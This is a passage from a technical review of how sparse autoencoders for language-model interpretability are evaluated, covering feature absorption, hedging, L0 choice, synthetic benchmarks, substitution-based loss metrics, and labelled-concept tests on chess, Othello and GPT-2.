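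The team also tried Till's proposed penalty on similar decoder directions. It did not help, because the directions of the four pairs also form a cross, rotated by 45 degrees, and are just as far apart. When the penalty used absolute similarities, as Till had suggested, some latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there. A duplicate latent has similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three. To reach an unused direction, it would have to pass through a position where all three similarities are about 0.71, which would raise the penalty from 1 to 2.1.

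Anders and colleagues point out that two sets of two features are a special case, because there are as many pairs as features. Two sets of ten would make 100 pairs from 20 features. Each pair would be rare, and an SAE with 20 latents could not give every pair its own latent. The team expected SAEs to find the true features in such data, unless particular pairs were strongly correlated.

### Absorption in trained SAEs

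Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can lower the loss, and they also tested whether training leads to it. They generated data from four perpendicular features, each with strength 1. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, so SAEs can find the true features when the data are simple enough.

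The researchers then made the second, specific feature occur only when the first, general one was present. They kept its frequency at 5% of inputs and changed nothing else. The latents for these two features now showed full absorption, as in the proof. The latents for the other two features, which were outside this hierarchy, stayed correct.

Two variations made the hierarchy less tidy. In one, the general feature's strength varied. In the other, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The following activations from the trained SAEs show partial absorption in both cases:

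| Variation | General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the general latent fires at about a fifth of its proper strength. Counting any activity as a detection gives the right answer there but not in the second row, where the feature is only a little weaker. Imperfect co-occurrence reduced the absorption but did not eliminate it.

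The same pattern appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that applies its limit across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The data had 12 features: ten independent ones, each present 15% of the time, a general one present 40% of the time, and a specific one present in 60% of the cases where the general one was. Chanin and colleagues allowed an average of two active latents per input. An average of 2.14 features were active, so the SAE could not use a separate latent for each. Full absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment shows that a limit on L0 can cause absorption even without a sparsity penalty, but the limit was slightly below the average number of active features, and the experiment did not test a looser one.

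### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption can occur only when an SAE has enough latents for both features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens with too few by training single-latent SAEs on data with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Ideally the latent would represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$. When the features were correlated, the latent mixed the two, which the paper calls feature hedging.

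Suppose $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$. Let $f_1$ occur alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with $f_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, and let the latent's direction tilt from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$. If the SAE reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto this direction, the average squared error is

$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

For a small tilt, the first term rises in proportion to $\theta^2$ and the second falls in proportion to $\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the error, however rarely $f_2$ occurs. The error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. In the experiment, $f_1$ was present in 25% of inputs and $f_2$ in 20% of those, so the best tilt is 13 degrees, which cuts the error from 0.050 to 0.038. At that tilt, the latent should contain 0.24 times as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$. The ratio in the trained SAE was about a quarter.

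Correlation without a strict hierarchy has a similar effect. The decoder adds a constant offset to every reconstruction, and this offset can include the amount of $f_2$ that is typical when the $f_1$ latent is inactive. When the latent is active, it lowers the error by adding the difference, roughly $P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$. If the features are independent, the difference is zero, and the trained latent contained no $f_2$, as expected. If they tend to occur together, the latent gains some of $f_2$. If they tend to exclude each other, it gains a negative amount of $f_2$, which may not correspond to any concept.

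A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that contains some of $f_2$ also fires when $f_2$ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the strict hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs alone, and a negative component of $f_2$ makes the latent fire less, so the penalty did not discourage the mixing. Adding a second latent restored the true features in the two cases where the features were correlated but not hierarchical.

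Hedging and absorption both mix features, but they call for opposite remedies:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder changes, decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder change together |
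| Gets worse as the SAE becomes | Wider | Narrower |

Since language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents, Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in nearly every SAE. To look for it in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new one's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. The difference was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and smaller in wide ones, but still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest tested. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages mostly changed an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets. These results confirm a prediction of the toy model, but they do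 not prove that the new latents are features of the language model, because the new latents could be mixtures too.

The trade-off also affects Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent absorption by requiring nested subsets of the latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own. A general latent in a small subset cannot rely on a specific latent outside it to fill gaps, so leaving gaps increases the loss. But the small subsets are in effect narrow SAEs, so hedging occurs in them. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner subset's loss a weight of 0.25 relative to the whole. Absorption and hedging have opposite signs in the encoder, and at this weight they roughly cancelled. The right weight depends on how often the features occur together, so one weight cannot suit every feature in a large model.

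### Reconstruction below the true L0

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can hedge if too few latents are allowed to fire. *Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, August 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tests this with BatchTopK SAEs. The researchers choose the features, so they know the average number active per input, which they call the true L0.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative part of it. The second SAE started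 at the correct solution, so the errors didn't arise because training failed to find it.

A larger example has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. SAEs trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, while at 18 many latents were still correct. An SAE built from the true features and limited to an average of 5 latents per input had a mean squared error of 4.88. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower, even though its latents were mixtures.

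The correct SAE does badly because it must leave out about half of the features present in a typical input, and it reconstructs nothing of those it leaves out. A mixed latent recovers some of this loss by including a little of the features that tend to occur with its own. As in hedging, a small tilt $\theta$ removes error in proportion to $\theta$ and adds error only in proportion to $\theta^2$. The paper proves that below the true L0 the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts anywhere near it moves away. An earlier post on the same idea, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, found a smaller gap in error with a limit closer to the true L0. With 20 features, a true L0 of 5 and a limit of 4, the errors were 0.42 for the mixed latents and 0.53 for the correct ones.

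Comparing designs on a frontier plot assumes that every L0 is an equally fair point of comparison. In this toy model, the mixed SAE ranks above the correct one at any L0 below 11. A training method that always found the true features would have a worse-looking frontier than existing methods, and researchers would reject it. This problem is more serious than imprecision, because measuring the error more precisely would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

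The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the correct SAE was not designed to run with half its latents switched off. At the true L0, the trained SAE matches the correct one, and a frontier comparison there would not mislead. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Raising L0 late in training may not make up for starting too low. SAEs that began at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong latents, while those that began at 20 and fell to 11 recovered the features. JumpReLU SAEs settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, so some designs may be less sensitive to the sparsity setting.

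### Estimating L0 for Gemma 2 2B

The first version of the paper proposed a test for mixed latents that projects many training activations onto every decoder direction and ranks the results. If each latent represents one feature, most projections should be close to zero, because most features are absent from any one activation. A mixed latent contains parts of many features, so it has larger positive and negative projections even on unrelated text. The score is the value at a chosen position in the ranking, ideally near the middle, and the L0 with the lowest score is the best candidate.

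The 2026 version of *Sparse but Wrong* relies mainly on a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. For $h$ latents with directions $d_i$,

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Two latents for perpendicular features have a similarity of zero. If each also contains 0.25 of the same third feature, the similarity rises to about 0.06. In the toy model with 50 features, the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. Both measures work without labelled data or knowledge of the features, but they require training SAEs at several L0s.

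Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, the average similarity was lowest near an L0 of 200, or between about 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 5, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 but rose sharply below about 200. Performance at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a labelled concept, also peaked near 200. Most public SAEs whose L0 the researchers could look up were below 100. If 200 is right, many SAEs in use have an L0 low enough that mixing lowers the error.

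The agreement with sparse probing is the best evidence for this estimate, since probing, unlike the similarity measure, uses labels. But the similarity measure assumes that true features are close to perpendicular. If related concepts have similar directions in a language model, as is plausible, then some of the directions in a correct SAE would be similar too. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most projections were even closer to zero than at 200, but others had become very large. The researchers take this as a sign that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. They recommend using the measure to rule out values that are clearly too low, and advise against using it to pick an exact one.

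### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Each of these toy models isolates one problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines the problems in one large data set, so that researchers can compare designs on the same features. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start out random and are adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15.

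To generate an activation, the program first selects which features are present. Their base probabilities range from 40% down to 0.05%, with most features rare, and there are weak random correlations between them. The program then applies a hierarchy of 128 trees covering 10,880 of the features. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be present at a time. For example, an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Finally, the program gives each remaining feature a strength and adds up the features' directions. A child's strength depends partly on its parent's. An average activation contains 34 features.

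Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests whether the decoder directions are right. It pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the pairs' absolute cosine similarity. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires).

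F1 and MCC can reveal faults that do not affect reconstruction error. In the "starts with S" example from the absorption proof, reconstruction is perfect under full absorption. But the general latent does not fire on "short", which accounts for a fifth of its cases, so its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. The "short" latent fires correctly, but its direction is half "starts with S", so its similarity to the true feature is only 0.71, which lowers MCC.

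Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0s from 15 to 45. The designs ranked very differently on reconstruction than on recovery of the true features, measured by MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but explained relatively little of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly to each other and fell between those two on both reconstruction and recovery. A researcher who chose a design by the sparsity-reconstruction frontier would have picked one of the worst at finding features.

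Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They pick the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on the remainder until they reach the limit. To find out why this reconstructs so well, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 to make the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their MCC and F1 fell. They apparently use chance overlaps between directions to fit the activation with latents whose features are absent. A more flexible encoder can therefore improve the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction for a reason unrelated to how well it identifies features. Bricken and colleagues had feared this when they chose a simple encoder.

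Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. For most designs, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly, as expected from hedging. The two recovery scores, F1 and MCC, also sometimes moved in opposite directions. When feature strengths varied a lot, MCC improved but F1 fell for every design, because weak features are hard to distinguish from overlap. The old L1 design had the highest MCC in that setting.

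The best design reached an F1 of about 0.88, well short of perfect recovery. Supervised classifiers trained on the activations, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from the correct answers, but their scores show that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features in a form that a simple classifier could use.

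Part of the gap comes from the SAE's width. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, hedging lowers the reconstruction error, so training for reconstruction encourages the SAE to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width deliberately, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same kind of gap in separate artificial data with 3,200 features, where three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. This outside evidence is useful because David Chanin is the first author of all the work on absorption, hedging and L0 described here. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later used SynthSAEBench to check whether task-based metrics track true quality.

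### What artificial data leave open

All of these experiments assume that activations are sums of features, each with one fixed direction, so they cannot test that assumption. Some concepts in language models appear to form circles instead of lying along single directions, and a single latent with one decoder direction cannot represent a circle. If many features are like this, it is unclear what it would mean for an SAE to find their true directions.

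Even if the assumption holds, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. The settings of SynthSAEBench are therefore informed guesses, and they can favour one SAE design over another. Two thirds of its features belong to trees, and Matryoshka SAEs are built to handle such hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when the researchers varied the depth of the trees, the correlations and the frequency of features, but every version included some hierarchy.

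Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is very unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable but not certain. Related concepts may lie close together in a real model, and a design could exploit that structure while doing poorly on random directions, which lack it. It is safer to conclude that a low error at a given L0 does not guarantee correct latents, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this and these experiments supply several.

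Measuring how often the scores mislead in practice requires tests on language models. Several patterns from SynthSAEBench also appear in those tests, including strong task results for Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction, and weak ones for Matching Pursuit SAEs despite good reconstruction. This makes it more plausible that hierarchy and correlation between features also make the scores misleading in real models, though other causes could produce the same rankings.

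## Experiments that put the reconstruction back into the model

Researchers can test an SAE on a real language model with the substitution used to compute loss recovered. They replace the activation at every token in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, then run the later layers as usual. If the SAE has kept the information those layers use, the model's predictions should hardly change.

Besides the increase in loss, researchers measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before the substitution, $P$, with those after it, $Q$:

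$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the model gives 40% to the token that actually comes next, 50% to a second token and 10% to a third. If the substitution swaps the last two probabilities, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.64.

### Why loss recovered is usually so high

Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. Setting it to zero deletes everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current token, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

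Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions from their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, into GPT-4 and measured a loss recovered of 98.2%. They estimated that training an ordinary language model to the same loss as this modified GPT-4 would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 13 with zeros, and that loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has a loss of $2.0 \times 10^{0.05} = 2.24$. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 scores

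$$\frac{13 - 2.24}{13 - 2.0} = 97.8\%$$

An SAE that raises the loss to 3.1 still scores 90%, although a model with that loss would need only about a six-thousandth of the compute. Both scores fall if the baseline is less destructive than zeros:

| Loss with the baseline | Score if the SAE raises loss to 2.24 | Score if the SAE raises loss to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 81.7% |
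| 5 | 92.0% | 63.3% |

Some researchers now use the average activation as the baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so because zeros are far from any activation the model normally produces, so using them exaggerates the damage. *SharedSAE* (2026), which uses one set of latents for several language models, also uses the average. *VASAE* (2026), which matches latents to words, still uses zeros. Scores from papers with different baselines are not comparable.

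The baseline does not affect how SAEs for the same model and layer rank, because the score always falls in proportion to the increase in loss. But it makes large differences look small. In the example with zeros, halving the increase in loss from 0.48 to 0.24 raises the score only from 95.6% to 97.8%.

### Errors of equal size that do unequal damage

A more serious problem with reconstruction error is that errors of the same size can do different amounts of damage to the model, which can affect rankings too. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 small by comparing the effect of replacing each activation with its reconstruction and with a random point at the same distance, so that the squared error was identical. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer, and the ratio for the loss was similar.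 For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Rescaling the original activation to the length of its reconstruction barely changed the predictions, so the gap came from the error's direction rather than from shrinkage. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so it was not only due to errors building up over many tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random error, but others did far more.

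These two substitutions did not have similar effects, so squared error does not measure how much of the model's behaviour is lost. An SAE design could lower its error by correcting parts of the reconstruction that hardly matter to the model. It would then look better on a frontier plot without preserving the model's behaviour any better.

Gurnee suspected that the random points might be a poor comparison, because random errors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, including any that the model mostly ignores. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the squared length of the error along the directions that affect the model's output. Suppose only a quarter of the directions affect the output, all equally. A random error has about a quarter of its squared length in those directions, so an SAE error of the same length that lies entirely within them increases KL divergence about four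 times as much. The whole gap could therefore arise because the model uses some directions more than others, even if the SAE errors are otherwise ordinary.

Heimersheim and Mendel soon found evidence for this explanation in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). Pushing GPT-2's activations in evenly random directions affected the model much less than pushing them in random directions that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. Pushing an activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one, though Heimersheim has since added a note expressing less confidence in this result. All of these pushes also removed part of the original activation, which does a lot of damage by itself.

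Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided the problem by pushing along the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance. With these baselines, most of Gurnee's gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors and realistic random errors had nearly the same effect, whatever the SAE's L0. The match varied considerably between layers, and they don't explain why. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that the effect disappears.

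So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful, at least in GPT-2 small. But the follow-ups confirm that the damage from an error depends heavily on its direction, which squared error ignores. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that squared error is an incomplete measure of damage. It predicted the damage well when they varied only the width of an SAE, but TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs with the same squared error.

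### When one direction dominates the error

Squared error also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this can be. Many language models produce a few extremely large values at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. As a result, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. If $w$ is that direction's share, then

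$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w\,\text{FVU}_{dominant} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{rest}$$

where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the second has very little weight. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

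An SAE can have a higher total error than another SAE but a lower error outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen activations so that they varied more equally across directions, then trained an SAE on them. Its error outside the dominant direction was 39% lower than a standard SAE's, but its total error was 2.4 times as high. This does not prove that it was the better SAE, because the model does use the dominant direction.

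Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the damage from substitution by up to 44% at the same number of active latents. The problem is not universal. The error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total error suggested in the first Gemma Scope collection and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, but about twice as high in Gemma Scope 2.

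### Training on predictions instead of activations

If squared error is a poor guide to damage, researchers can train SAEs to reduce the damage itself. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call the result an end-to-end SAE. They substitute the SAE's output during training and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

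where $y$ is the model's normal prediction, $\hat{y}$ is its prediction after the substitution, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Nothing in this loss requires $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$, so the SAE might obtain the right predictions by making later layers compute them differently. To discourage this, a second version adds the squared error between the normal and altered activations at all later layers.

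Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with similar effects on the loss:

| Trained to minimise | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% of the amount that standard SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAEs more latents or data did not noticeably improve their tradeoff between L0 and loss. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs use latents to represent patterns in the data that matter little to the model's predictions.

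They also considered whether training on the evaluation score would make it a worse measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. They argue that it is the right target, because a good explanation of a network should account for its performance. However, the version trained only on KL divergence illustrates the risk, because its reconstructions led to much larger errors at every later layer than a standard SAE's, even though the final predictions were about as good. Two runs with different random starting points also learned quite different latents. Many sets of latents can evidently produce similar predictions, so good predictions alone do not identify the features the model uses. Adding the error at later layers to the training loss largely solved both problems.

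Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing GPT-2's activations along the directions of end-to-end latents did not change the model's predictions more than pushing along standard latents did. At similar L0, latents from the end-to-end version trained only on KL divergence had the weakest effect. They caution that comparing the SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

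Much of the advantage in loss is easy to obtain without full end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the increase in loss by 20% to 50%, and in most settings it matched or beat full end-to-end training. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead froze the SAE and trained small additions to the language model to make it work better with the reconstructions.

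Combining such methods brought little extra benefit, so Karvonen concludes that they correct the same simple error. Chen and colleagues' method shows especially clearly that the loss can improve without better latents, since it leaves every latent's encoder and decoder unchanged. Part of the improvement is that the language model becomes less sensitive to the SAE's errors.

Karvonen also found that full end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than briefly fine-tuned ones on several SAEBench tests, including one for absorption, despite a similar loss. One possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process consecutive tokens together, whereas standard training can shuffle activations from many texts. Larger batches made little difference in Karvonen's short fine-tuning stage, but they could still matter over a full training run. Karvonen also notes that end-to-end latents may be closer to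 the model's own computations but harder to detect with these tests.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Wider SAEs have lower errors, but Gao and colleagues' scaling curves fitted much better when they assumed that some error would always remain. Engels and colleagues studied this leftover in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation as well as possible, which splits the error into two parts:

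$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

We would expect the linear part, $Bx$, if the SAE has no latents for some features, because a matrix can pick the missing features out of the activation when feature directions are nearly perpendicular. The remainder, $r$, is the nonlinear part. The linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Its direction differed substantially from that of the activation, so it was not just a correction for shrinkage.

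As SAEs with similar L0 became wider, the nonlinear part stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers, so nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part. A better algorithm for choosing which latents fire reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but also left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues then trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a wider SAE could still learn.

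Two SAEs with the same squared error can therefore have different faults. One may lack latents for ordinary features, while the other may have errors that extra width would not fix. Putting the reconstruction back into the model does not distinguish these faults well either. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

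### Preserving behaviour with the wrong latents

Substitution tests only the sum of the active latents, because that is all the later layers receive. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested what happens when the same SAE's latents appear in new combinations. They built synthetic activations by replacing each active latent in a real activation with another that fires about equally often, at the same strength. They then moved real activations step by step towards the synthetic ones and recorded when the model's final layer changed fastest. This happened after 50 steps on average, compared with 41 when the target was a real activation and 52 when it was a random point. Choosing latents that also matched the angles between the original ones reduced the average to 43 steps.

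Even these more careful combinations lacked the plateaus found around real activations, where small changes have little effect on the output. A good reconstruction therefore does not imply that the latents are independent parts that researchers can recombine freely.

Low damage from substitution also does not imply that people can understand the latents. In the colour-shape example, the SAE with nine composites would have a loss recovered of 100% and a KL divergence of zero, although it has no latent for "blue". The SAE with full absorption would have the same scores, although its "starts with S" latent misses "short". In real models, too, less damage does not necessarily mean more useful latents. Delisle and Tan's remedy made substitution less harmful, but when they used 20 latents to classify texts in four data sets, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model.

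## Tests with labelled concepts in trained models

To check whether latents match concepts, researchers need data with known concepts. Artificial activations meet that need, but they come from a formula instead of a trained model. Researchers can instead study a trained model in a narrow setting with concepts that are easy to label, such as the pieces on a chessboard, the names in a sentence or the first letter of a word. They train the SAE without the labels, then use the labels to see which latents respond to which concepts.

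These tests need a baseline, because a model may not represent a concept that people find obvious. A common baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the labels to detect a concept in the activations. If a probe can detect a concept and no latent can, the activations contained the information and the SAE failed to isolate it. If the probe also fails, the SAE may not be the reason that no latent detects the concept.

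### Chess and Othello boards

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. Linear probes can still recover the position of nearly every piece from the activations, and the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each model, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on the 512-dimensional activations after the sixth layer.

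The labels are statements such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 statements, and Othello has 128. The team computed two scores from them, both based on F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Coverage measures whether single latents match single statements. A latent counts as on when its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each statement $g$ in the set $G$, the score takes the F1 of the latent $i$ and threshold $t$ that detect it best, then averages over all statements:

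$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(i,t;g)$$

Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list every statement that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, whenever a latent fires, they mark the statements on its list as true. They then compare the resulting board with the real one and average the F1 over positions. A latent can miss most cases of a statement without lowering this score, as long as other latents cover those cases.

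Composite latents therefore affect the two scores differently. In the colour-shape example, an SAE with six separate latents would score 1 on both. In the SAE with nine composites, the "blue square" latent has a precision of 1 for blue but a recall of one third, since it misses blue circles and blue triangles. Its F1 is 0.5, and the coverage of the whole SAE is also 0.5. Reconstruction would still be perfect, because one of the three blue latents fires on every blue object.

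The best scores on the two games were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs of the trained models look more like the nine composites than the six separate latents. They hold most of the information about the board, but their latents are poor detectors of individual pieces. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that many latents detect a configuration of several pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3.

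F1 should be compared with a baseline. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the statement's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The researchers tested strategic concepts, including whether the player to move can give check. The best latent scored 0.54 for the trained model and 0.52 for the model with random weights. An always-on latent would also score 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of positions, so the 0.54 is almost no evidence that the latent represents a chess concept. For the same reason, the researchers left out pieces that were still on their starting squares. An SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

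For forks and pins, two tactical patterns, the best latents scored only 0.38 and 0.33. But the probes scored only 0.68 and 0.67, so the model may not represent these patterns as directions, in which case no SAE of this kind could have found them.

The new scores separated some SAEs that the frontier did not. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents lay on the same curve of L0 against loss recovered, but the wider ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Part of the gain in coverage could be an artefact, since coverage uses the best-matching latent for each statement and a wider SAE has more latents to choose from. The new scores also changed the comparison of training methods. The team introduced p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. On chess, Gated SAEs recovered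 more of the loss than standard SAEs trained with p-annealing, but the two had similar coverage.

Both new scores were, however, highest near the frontier's elbow, where adding more active latents stops improving the reconstruction by much. The latents there also made the most sense when the researchers inspected them by hand. In these models, then, L0 and loss recovered helped to choose a sensible sparsity for a given design, but were little help in telling which width had better latents.

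### Names in GPT-2 small

A concept that matters to chess players may play no part in the model's computation. Makelov and colleagues raised this concern about board games and chose a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had traced. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A few groups of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, perform the relevant computation. It depends on three attributes: the indirect object's name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first.

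The yardstick here is a supervised dictionary, meaning a set of directions computed from the labels. The direction for a name is the average activation on sentences with that name as the indirect object, minus the overall average:

$$u_{IO=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid IO=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

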